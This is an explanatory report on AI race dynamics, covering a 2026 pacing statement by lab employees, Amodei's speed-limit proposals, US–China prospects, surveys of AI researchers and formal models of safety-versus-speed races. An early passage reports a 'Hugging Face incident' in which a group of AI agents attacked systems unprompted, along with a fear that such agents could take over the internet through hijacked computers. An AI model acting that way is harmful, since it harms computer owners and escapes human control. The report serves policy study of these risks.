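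Two other signers, both at Anthropic, drew different conclusions from similar fears. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger agreed that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, but he believed the company was trying its best. Both men had signed the statement in July, and the list of signers does not show this disagreement.

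The following weekend Amodei called for pacing in his own name. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he had seen from the Hugging Face incident how a group of agents could behave when nobody had asked them to attack anything. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

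He also explained that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangerous ones to come. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The greater value he places on extra time helps to explain why his view of slowing down changed so much while his view of China hardly changed.

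His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The first step makes the others possible, because evaluators inside a company can verify whether it is keeping its promises. Karpf noted that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, said when she signed the July statement that Hassabis had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

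On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

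The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits, since researchers could keep using older models during the waits. Häggström has a strong case against the voluntary wait but a weaker one against the proposed law.

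### Would China slow down?

In the Trump administration's first response, on 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". His remarks express an almost pure winner-take-all belief about nations.

Bessent gave a good reason for the United States not to pause alone, but the signers had asked for tools that would let it and China both slow down and check on each other. Moore, who wanted America to keep its lead, signed on the understanding that any slowdown would have to be international and enforceable. Ball thought the two countries would be enough to begin with, since many others would follow.

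It is harder to say whether China would agree. Michael Thiessen, an engineer at Google, pointed out that China had indicated a desire to work together on safety. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, the Chinese lab formerly known as Zhipu, has gone further than almost any American counterpart by signing the 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence. But Zhang doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and his company has said it wants to build AGI.

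Checking on each other also requires technology that barely exists. Mowshowitz mentions a promising result from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. If a developer reports enough detail about a computation, someone else can repeat it and get exactly the same numbers inside the model. In principle, an inspector could use this to test whether a data centre had done the work its owner reported, but it would not reveal a hidden data centre. Open weights are another difficulty, because nobody can recall a capable model once people have downloaded it.

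Amodei's version of a deal might not attract China. He wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so that America can slow down without losing its lead. The United States has little reason to accept a deal that gives up its lead, but China may see these terms as a proposal to make its second place permanent. China might still accept if it were frightened enough of losing control of AI, or if the United States offered it something else.

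The two governments did begin to cooperate on a small scale. In September, the White House agreed with China on an incident-reporting hotline, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. The hotline does far less than a limit on the pace of AI development would, but it shows that the administration was still willing to cooperate with Beijing to some extent after Bessent's remark.

### Who would gain from the rules?

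Companies that call for regulation invite suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. OpenAI helped word this request, and the market leaders endorsed it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Some signers had similar doubts. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture, but he thought governments needed to understand what was coming.

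Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. If one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, a three-month wait only for models that advance the frontier would cut its lead to three months, while the same wait for every developer would leave the lead at six. Brandon Houghton, another OpenAI signer, warned that rules for public models alone could push the most advanced ones into private use, where only a select few would have them.

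The companies' lobbying gives a better reason for suspicion than the statement does. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI seems to prefer international restraint some years from now to local restraint now. This looks less like classic regulatory capture, since a company hoping to burden smaller rivals might welcome compulsory audits. A defender could reply that 50 different state laws would be a poor way to control a global technology, but any pacing agreement would also need audits.

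### Could the labs stop by themselves?

Some of the people asking the US government for help set the pace of AI development themselves, so a critic can fairly ask why they don't just slow down. Most signers would answer that a rival would take their place. Two of them, Stephanie Chan and Penington, also raised the problem of antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Amodei likewise wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

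This is a good answer for limits on the speed of progress, but not for every measure. A lab can admit evaluators or move researchers from capabilities to safety without anyone's permission. Mowshowitz thinks more safety work would even be in each lab's selfish interest. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the pauses at OpenAI show that a lab can act alone, at least for short periods.

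Others doubted that the request would influence the US government. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that employee letters work when they pressure managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive in 2023, and that physicists had achieved little by petitioning against nuclear weapons. A second reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are extremely useful to officials who know that they don't understand the subject, because these officials can point to a credible public signal to justify acting.

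Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signers should have been much blunter. They began by writing that AI could create a far better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares compared them to engineers who think a bridge may well collapse and announce that it could greatly improve people's commutes. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but believed that many of the signers would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

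## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys, unlike petitions, include people who disagree, so researchers can use them to estimate how common a view is and which other views go with it. Since 2016, researchers have surveyed thousands of AI specialists about the speed of development, safety research, openness and military work. Most respondents to the largest survey worked at universities. Respondents were asked whether AGI was inevitable, whether AI might suddenly speed up progress, and whom they would trust to shape AI. These questions are related to winner-take-all beliefs but do not measure them directly.

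### Inevitable AGI and the wish for speed

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest of these surveys. A team at University College London (UCL) collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey, a response rate of 7.6%, and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

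A quarter of the respondents worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. Universities and research organisations employed 77% of them, and only 23%, about 980 people, worked in industry or government. That smaller group included civil servants and people at every kind of company, so the results are weak evidence about frontier labs.

Just over half the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's full report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among the main findings. The team did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so respondents who expected it in 2027 and in 2200 could give the same answer.

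Four in ten respondents disagreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible", while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). People who called AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree, and O’Donovan and colleagues found the difference statistically significant.

At least 43% of the respondents who considered AGI inevitable did not agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Overall, 51% considered AGI inevitable and 29% agreed with developing AI that quickly. Even if everyone in the 29% also considered AGI inevitable, they would make up only 57% of those who did (29 divided by 51).

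The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Among people who called AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend), compared with 1% of those who did not believe in AGI. Doubters named hype more often than believers did, by 10% to 2%.

Belief in inevitable AGI was associated with both more support for speed and more fear of disaster, though not necessarily in the same people, since the 5% could all have been believers who opposed speed. But many AI researchers do expect both great benefits and great risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% expected both, about twice the share among the public.

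Hardly any respondents mentioned a race between countries. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question about their main worry, about seven (0.2%) named geopolitics, including one who feared "a new cold war-era". About 145 (3.9%) worried most about a few dominant actors controlling AI, a worry closer to fear of what a winner might do. Another 1.6% worried most about rapid development, and 1% that progress might slow down.

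These figures are good evidence that competition with China was not most researchers' main concern in mid-2024, but much weaker evidence that researchers rejected the idea of a race. Each person named only one worry, so someone who believed in the race could have put misinformation or unemployment first. Someone who expected their own country to win might not have been worried about the race at all.

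In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding of the answers, found that only about 3% of researchers named human extinction or something similar as a concern. The share was about the same in universities and industry. Karanam takes this as a corrective to the media's interest in extinction. The finding does count against the idea that researchers think about little else, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction unlikely, because a person can think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still be more worried about what it is doing now.

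### Why inevitability is only a stand-in

The UCL survey comes closest to testing whether winner-take-all beliefs make people want to go faster when it links believing AGI is inevitable to wanting speed. This is a poor test, because believing that AGI will arrive doesn't imply any view about who will benefit from it. If 20 of 100 people who think AGI is inevitable also think the winner takes all, and 40 of the 100 want maximum speed, the 40 might include all 20 of the winner-take-all believers or none of them.

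People could also have wanted speed for reasons unrelated to a race. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to want it sooner, whoever builds it. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable may see slowing down as futile rather than as a way to lose the race.

Optimism alone could produce the whole correlation. Tech Brew reports that those who called AGI inevitable were also more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers divide evenly into optimists and pessimists with the following views.

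| Group | Think AGI inevitable | Want maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 70% | 45% |
| Pessimists | 30% | 15% |

Suppose also that within each group, believing AGI is inevitable makes no difference to whether a person wants maximum speed. In the whole sample, 36% of believers will still want it, compared with 24% of everyone else, because most believers are optimists. Persuading a pessimist that AGI is inevitable would not make that person more likely to want speed.

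The phrase "as quickly as possible" is also a problem because it does not distinguish between one lab slowing down and all of them slowing down together. Someone who thinks second place is worthless might disagree with the UCL statement because they want everyone to slow down, or agree with it because they assume nobody else will.

### Speed when nobody falls behind

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues in the previous year. The research organisation AI Impacts had run earlier surveys in the series in 2016 and 2022. Of the people contacted for this one, 15% took part. It ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, according to the peer-reviewed version published under the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

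One survey asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, with the instruction, "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally."

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

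Faster progress was favored by 38.4% of respondents and slower progress by 34.7%. Under the added instruction, every project would slow equally, so the leader would keep its lead and China would gain no advantage. Respondents who took the instruction seriously and still chose "faster" must have had reasons other than fear of losing a race, such as impatience for the benefits or a low estimate of the danger.

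When told in 2023 to disregard competition, only about a third of the AI researchers surveyed wanted a slowdown. This suggests that an enforceable agreement might not persuade most researchers to support one. However, some respondents may have ignored the instruction and answered as if they were choosing for their own lab or country.

The result is not directly comparable with UCL's. People who liked the current speed would probably disagree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and those who wanted "somewhat faster" progress might too, so UCL's four in ten probably includes people who didn't want a slowdown.

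"Current speed" also means something different now than it did in 2023. Respondents that year expected it to take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. By July 2026, according to the employee statement on pacing, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A researcher who was content with the speed of 2023 could now want a slowdown without having changed their mind about how fast AI should develop.

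With a response rate of 15%, respondents' views could differ from those of everyone invited. Suppose that 20% of the people who wanted slower progress answered the survey, but only 13% of everyone else did. The overall response rate would still be about 15%, and 34.7% of respondents would still want slower progress, but the true share among everyone invited would be 26%. If people who wanted slower progress were instead less likely to respond than others, the true share would be higher than 34.7%. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates. This is better evidence against bias in characteristics such as where people studied than against bias in opinions.

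#### Explosive progress and catastrophe

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues also asked about one of the main arguments behind winner-take-all beliefs, that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. So the idea was not limited to Silicon Valley, although only 299 people answered that question.

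Someone can accept the argument without holding a winner-take-all belief, because everyone might get access to the faster progress, or nobody might be able to control it. Still, if enough people answered both questions, researchers could run a better test than the UCL comparison by checking whether people who found the argument likely differed from those who didn't in wanting slower progress.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something as bad, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Asked about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Amodei and Aschenbrenner give that fear as one reason for wanting democracies to stay ahead, but a respondent could share it and still think that a race would make matters worse.

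O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing of the extinction questions. The objection has some merit, because wording made a large difference elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every job was 2116, even though the two questions seem to call for similar answers. The exact probabilities of extinction therefore deserve little weight, but it is notable that so few respondents dismissed the possibility.

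#### Support for safety research

Respondents agreed much more about safety research than about speed. The share who said that society should give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Grace and colleagues asked about society's priorities, but didn't ask whether respondents would accept a later release or a smaller budget for making AI more capable. Respondents could want both more safety research and faster progress, and some probably did, since 70% favoured the first and 38% favoured the second. An engineer with a winner-take-all belief can also want more safety research, as long as it doesn't delay the next model.

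#### Doubts about the finish line

Many researchers doubted that the labs were heading for AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reported that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had surveyed 475 of its members and presented the results at its annual meeting in Philadelphia. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% chose designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

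Academics who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI have little reason to care which lab is ahead. They could therefore be less likely to hold winner-take-all beliefs, even if they agree with lab staff about how much power AGI would bring. The choice between pursuing AGI and keeping its risks acceptable is harder to interpret, because advocates of racing usually say that they want both and that they will keep the risks acceptable by getting to AGI first.

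### Whom researchers trust, and what they would share

In the worked example, how much a person fears losing depends on L, the value they place on a rival's victory. A 2019 survey came close to measuring L. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

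The respondents imagined various organisations "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". They rated how much they would trust each to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal).

Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN scored above 2, and the European Union scored 1.98. Among technology companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft received relatively high scores. Respondents trusted the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba significantly less than every American company on the list except Facebook.

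Zhang and colleagues compared some of these ratings with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The last row of the table is from a separate question, also answered on a scale from 0 to 3, about how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years.

| Subject | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
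| Trust in the US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The figure for the military comes only from researchers who worked in the United States. They trusted the military less than half as much as the public did.

Researchers with these views would be poorly suited to a national AI race. They trusted the UN and the EU more than their own country's military, which suggests that an international project would have appealed to them more than the government-led one that Aschenbrenner later proposed. They did prefer American companies to Chinese ones, so they might well have placed a lower value on a Chinese victory than on an American one.

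Trust also varied with where respondents had studied. Those who had been undergraduates in China trusted both the Chinese and the Western companies more than those who had studied in the United States did. Colleagues in a workplace that recruits from many countries are therefore likely to have very different estimates of L for the same rival.

Competition between the United States and China ranked last of the 13 issues on importance. People who had studied in China rated it 2.26, those who had studied in the United States 1.90, and those who had studied in Europe 1.59. Zhang and colleagues caution that the low score may result from their wording. The question was about managing the risks of competition, and a respondent could think those risks serious but doubt that companies and governments would manage them well. The respondents also answered three years before ChatGPT and the 2022 chip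 controls. Even so, the UCL team found a similar result five years later, when hardly anyone named geopolitics as their main worry.

#### Openness

A developer who believes that the winner will take all has a reason to keep its methods secret, but in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84% of researchers thought that a high-level description of methods must be shared every time. Only 22% said the same of the trained model, and on average respondents thought that researchers should be encouraged, not required, to release their code, training data and models.

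A majority (59%) also agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or gave it higher priority. People in universities and industry did not differ significantly in how much they thought researchers should share.

Respondents were willing to hold some things back, but the review question was about ethics and harm, not competition. A lab that withholds a model because criminals might misuse it behaves the same way as one that withholds it because a competitor might copy it. Sutskever and Karpathy gave both kinds of reasons in the OpenAI emails. To find out which reason matters more to researchers, a survey would have to include a case in which publication helps a competitor but harms nobody else.

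By 2024 most of the UCL respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define "open source", so some respondents may have meant only open weights and others the code and training data as well. Most also thought that the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. University researchers who can't afford to train a frontier model have a practical reason to want free access to one, whatever they think about races. The majority in favour of open models might be much smaller inside frontier labs, where openness would mean giving away the employer's main product.

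### Motives for taking or refusing defence work

Surveys give a more mixed picture of attitudes to military work than Google's staff letters did, and much depends on the kind of work.

In a survey of AI researchers by Zhang and colleagues, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. Google had given up Project Maven a year earlier, and 59% of respondents supported that decision while 9% opposed it.

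Of the AI researchers surveyed, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. This is easier to say than to do, and only a tiny fraction of Google's staff resigned over Maven. The comparison is a little unfair, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and most Google employees were not AI researchers, but it is still a good reason not to treat the 31% as a forecast.

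In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), CSET researchers Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed people with AI skills at American companies in six metropolitan areas. They used LinkedIn to find them, emailed about 4,000 between March and May 2020, and received 160 responses (4%). Most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees.

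In a survey by Aiken and colleagues, 38% of AI workers felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. This is evidence against the idea that AI workers as a group refuse to help the military. But the response rate was very low, at one in 25, and people with strong views may have been more or less likely to reply. Leaving defence and security out of the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate.

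When respondents gave the best reason for defence work in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding. One wrote, "Cool projects". When they chose from a list, interesting problems came first. The most common reason against defence work was fear of causing harm, which 59% mentioned.

Respondents in this small sample also chose which changes would make them more willing to do such work. A greater threat to the United States from foreign adversaries would increase the willingness of 40% of those who already felt positive about defence work (about 21 of 53 people), but only 9% of those who felt negative (about 3 of 33).

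If the respondents judged their own motives correctly, talk of a foreign threat strengthens the commitment of people who already agree and persuades few others. A company that recruits with warnings about China would then change its workforce mainly by affecting who chooses to work there. That is consistent with Palantir's emphasis on patriotism and with the absence of national security from the frontier labs' careers pages. People can misjudge what would change their minds, though, and a threat that seemed remote in early 2020 might be more persuasive now.

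Other changes appealed more widely. The most popular was the chance to provide a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, which ranked first among both supporters and opponents of defence work. Around 40% of respondents said that stronger commitments to safety would make them more willing to do defence work. In a randomised part of the survey, 86% said they would work on predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42% for headsets for American soldiers.

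People who had worked for an employer with defence contracts were more positive than those who hadn't, which could result from selection or persuasion.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the UCL respondents how government funding for AI should change. Respondents favoured health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about the military. A winner-take-all believer who expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably rank the military higher, but someone who expected companies to build the decisive systems anyway might see no need for the government to pay.

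### Security practitioners and the public

A recent survey suggests that many people who work on national security are wary of an AI race. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A majority estimated the risk of catastrophe from AI to be at or above the highest level they personally found acceptable. In balancing speed and safety, they leaned towards caution, and they would not have made general-purpose, highly autonomous systems a priority.

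People who spend their careers defending a country against its rivals can still prefer a slower approach to AI. The survey's sample is too small to represent everyone in national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The respondents' preference for caution doesn't show what they would choose if China refused to be cautious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could agree with them about the ideal balance and still think it too risky for the United States.

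The American public cares more about leading. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. In the survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The share was 56% among people aged 65 or over and 26% among those under 30.

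These opinions are not based on much knowledge of which country is ahead. Specialists such as Kyle Chan put the Chinese labs behind the American leaders, but 36% of people thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Wanting to lead is also a much weaker attitude than a winner-take-all belief, because a person can want their country to have the best AI without thinking that second place would be a disaster.

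### What a survey of lab staff would need to ask

None of these surveys covered both whether frontier-lab staff think second place is worth little and whether they would support slowing down. GovAI's *New Survey* came closest to reaching the right people. GovAI, a research organisation, invited 92 leading experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the labs should do. It received 51 responses (55%) and found broad agreement on many safety practices. But lab staff were only part of this small group, which GovAI had chosen for its expertise. The statements also did not address what respondents thought a lab would lose by adopting these practices.

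The July 2026 statement on pacing and the interviews by Field and colleagues don't fill this gap. Winner-take-all believers are predicted to oppose slowing down alone more than slowing down together, but none of these sources tests that prediction among the people it concerns most.

Testing it would not take many questions. A questionnaire for lab staff could include these:

1. How good would the outcome be, from 0 to 100, if another American lab built AGI before yours? What if a Chinese lab did?
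2. Should your lab slow down for six months if its rivals carry on?
3. Should it slow down for six months if its main rivals do the same and each can check the others?
4. How likely is a catastrophe if development continues at its present speed?

The first question measures L for two different rivals. If the prediction is right, people who give low scores should be more likely than their colleagues to say no to the second question, but no more likely to say no to the third. The fourth question would separate people who oppose slowing down because they fear losing from people who see no danger. Asking how many shares each person owns and when they joined would also help, because financial interest and selection could each produce the same pattern.

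A fairly small sample would be enough to detect a large effect, though not a small one. With 100 believers and 100 others, a difference of 20 percentage points, such as 30% against 50% in favour of slowing alone, would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

Getting 200 lab employees to answer is harder. At Aiken and colleagues' 4% response rate, it would take 5,000 invitations, almost as many as Anthropic has staff on LinkedIn. The few who replied might also have unusually strong opinions. A lab could get a much higher response rate by surveying its own staff, but employees might then give the answers their managers had endorsed. To avoid this, the lab could send the invitations while an outside organisation collected the answers and kept the names from the lab.

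## Experiments and formal models of racing

Surveys can show that two opinions are correlated, but not that one causes the other. To learn whether competition makes developers less careful, researchers have built mathematical models of races and run small races with paid volunteers. They have done much less to find out whether merely describing AI development as a race makes people less careful.

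### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

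Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity expresses the winner-take-all belief mathematically. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to L = 0 in the earlier worked example. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to L = 50.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while skill can be worth ten. If μ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat the most skilful one.

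Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, nobody knows how capable anyone is, and both teams start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 10 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so the expected gain is about 0.08. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds 0.1 to the risk of disaster, which is an expected loss of 0.05. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%.

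With n teams, the teams stop cutting safety at a level of μ/(en), where μ is the importance of skill and e is the enmity between teams. If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they keep full safety. More teams or more enmity makes the outcome more dangerous, while a greater role for skill makes it safer.

Teams behave differently when they know more about capability. If each team knows only its own, weak teams cut precautions and strong ones don't need to. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The second team will drop its precautions for as long as winning seems worth the risk, and the leader has to drop its own far enough to stay in front. The leader's safety level then equals the gap divided by the enmity between teams. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's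 safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
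| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Extra teams can add to the danger, but they can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

### Should rivals know how close they are?

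Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In every case they tabulated, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead chooses a moderate level of safety, while one that learns it is level with a rival has a strong reason to cut safety to get ahead.

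This finding supports secrecy less than it appears to. No lab can choose to be ignorant of its own abilities, so the practical choice is between the last two columns, where the differences are smaller and publicity is sometimes safer. The finding also concerns information about capabilities, not safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that sharing technologies or discoveries could reduce enmity, and warned that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

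In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a model in which the team with the highest score always wins. They used a number called "decisiveness" to represent how reliably a small lead produces a win. A state whose performance is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 99% of the time if it is 10. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the benefit of discovering that one side is far behind, which lets both relax, outweighs the harm of discovering that they are close.

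An engineer who thinks, like Aschenbrenner, that a lead of a few months could be decisive has some reason to fear openness about progress, while one who expects luck and later effort to matter should welcome it. In the case of the Manhattan Project, better information might have prevented a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that, had he known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

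They also identified a possible drawback of relying on each other's safety work. The race becomes more dangerous as the overall risk depends more on the loser's precautions relative to the winner's, because each state can leave the effort to the other. This is a reason for rivals to divide up safety research carefully, but hardly a reason to keep a useful safety technique secret.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, two companies continually adjust their speed while watching each other. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating on a slowdown more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important.

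The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety once and can't react. They can use information to judge how close the race is, but not to catch a cheat. A slowdown agreement lasts for months or years, and each side needs to see whether the other is keeping to it. Fudenberg and Koh's model is therefore the better guide to proposals such as Amodei's plan for evaluators inside each company. Even with evaluators, the information would be imperfect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong.

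### Short races, crowded races and long leads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studied how the length of a race affects safety. In its simulation, 100 developers compete in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. In the main example, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

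When the prize was 100 rounds away, it was worth 100 units per round, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4 units. Unsafe developers took over unless the risk of a setback was very high. When the prize was a million rounds away, it was worth only 0.01 units per round, and safe developers did better as long as the risk of a setback or of being caught was high enough. Expecting AGI soon can therefore have the same effect on a developer as expecting a bigger prize.

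In a short race, the outcome depends on the size of the risk:

- **Below 33%**, developers as a group do better if everyone is unsafe. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast, so they come out ahead if they keep their gains more than two-thirds of the time.
- **Between 33% and 78%**, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.
- **Above 78%**, safe behaviour spreads without any help.

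Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle range of risk, and that in the lowest range it would hold back useful progress. This may be sensible advice about a product whose failure bankrupts its maker, but it treats a 30% risk as acceptable, which would be terrible advice about a technology that might kill bystanders. They found similar results when a setback also hurt the other developers, but they still measured welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else.

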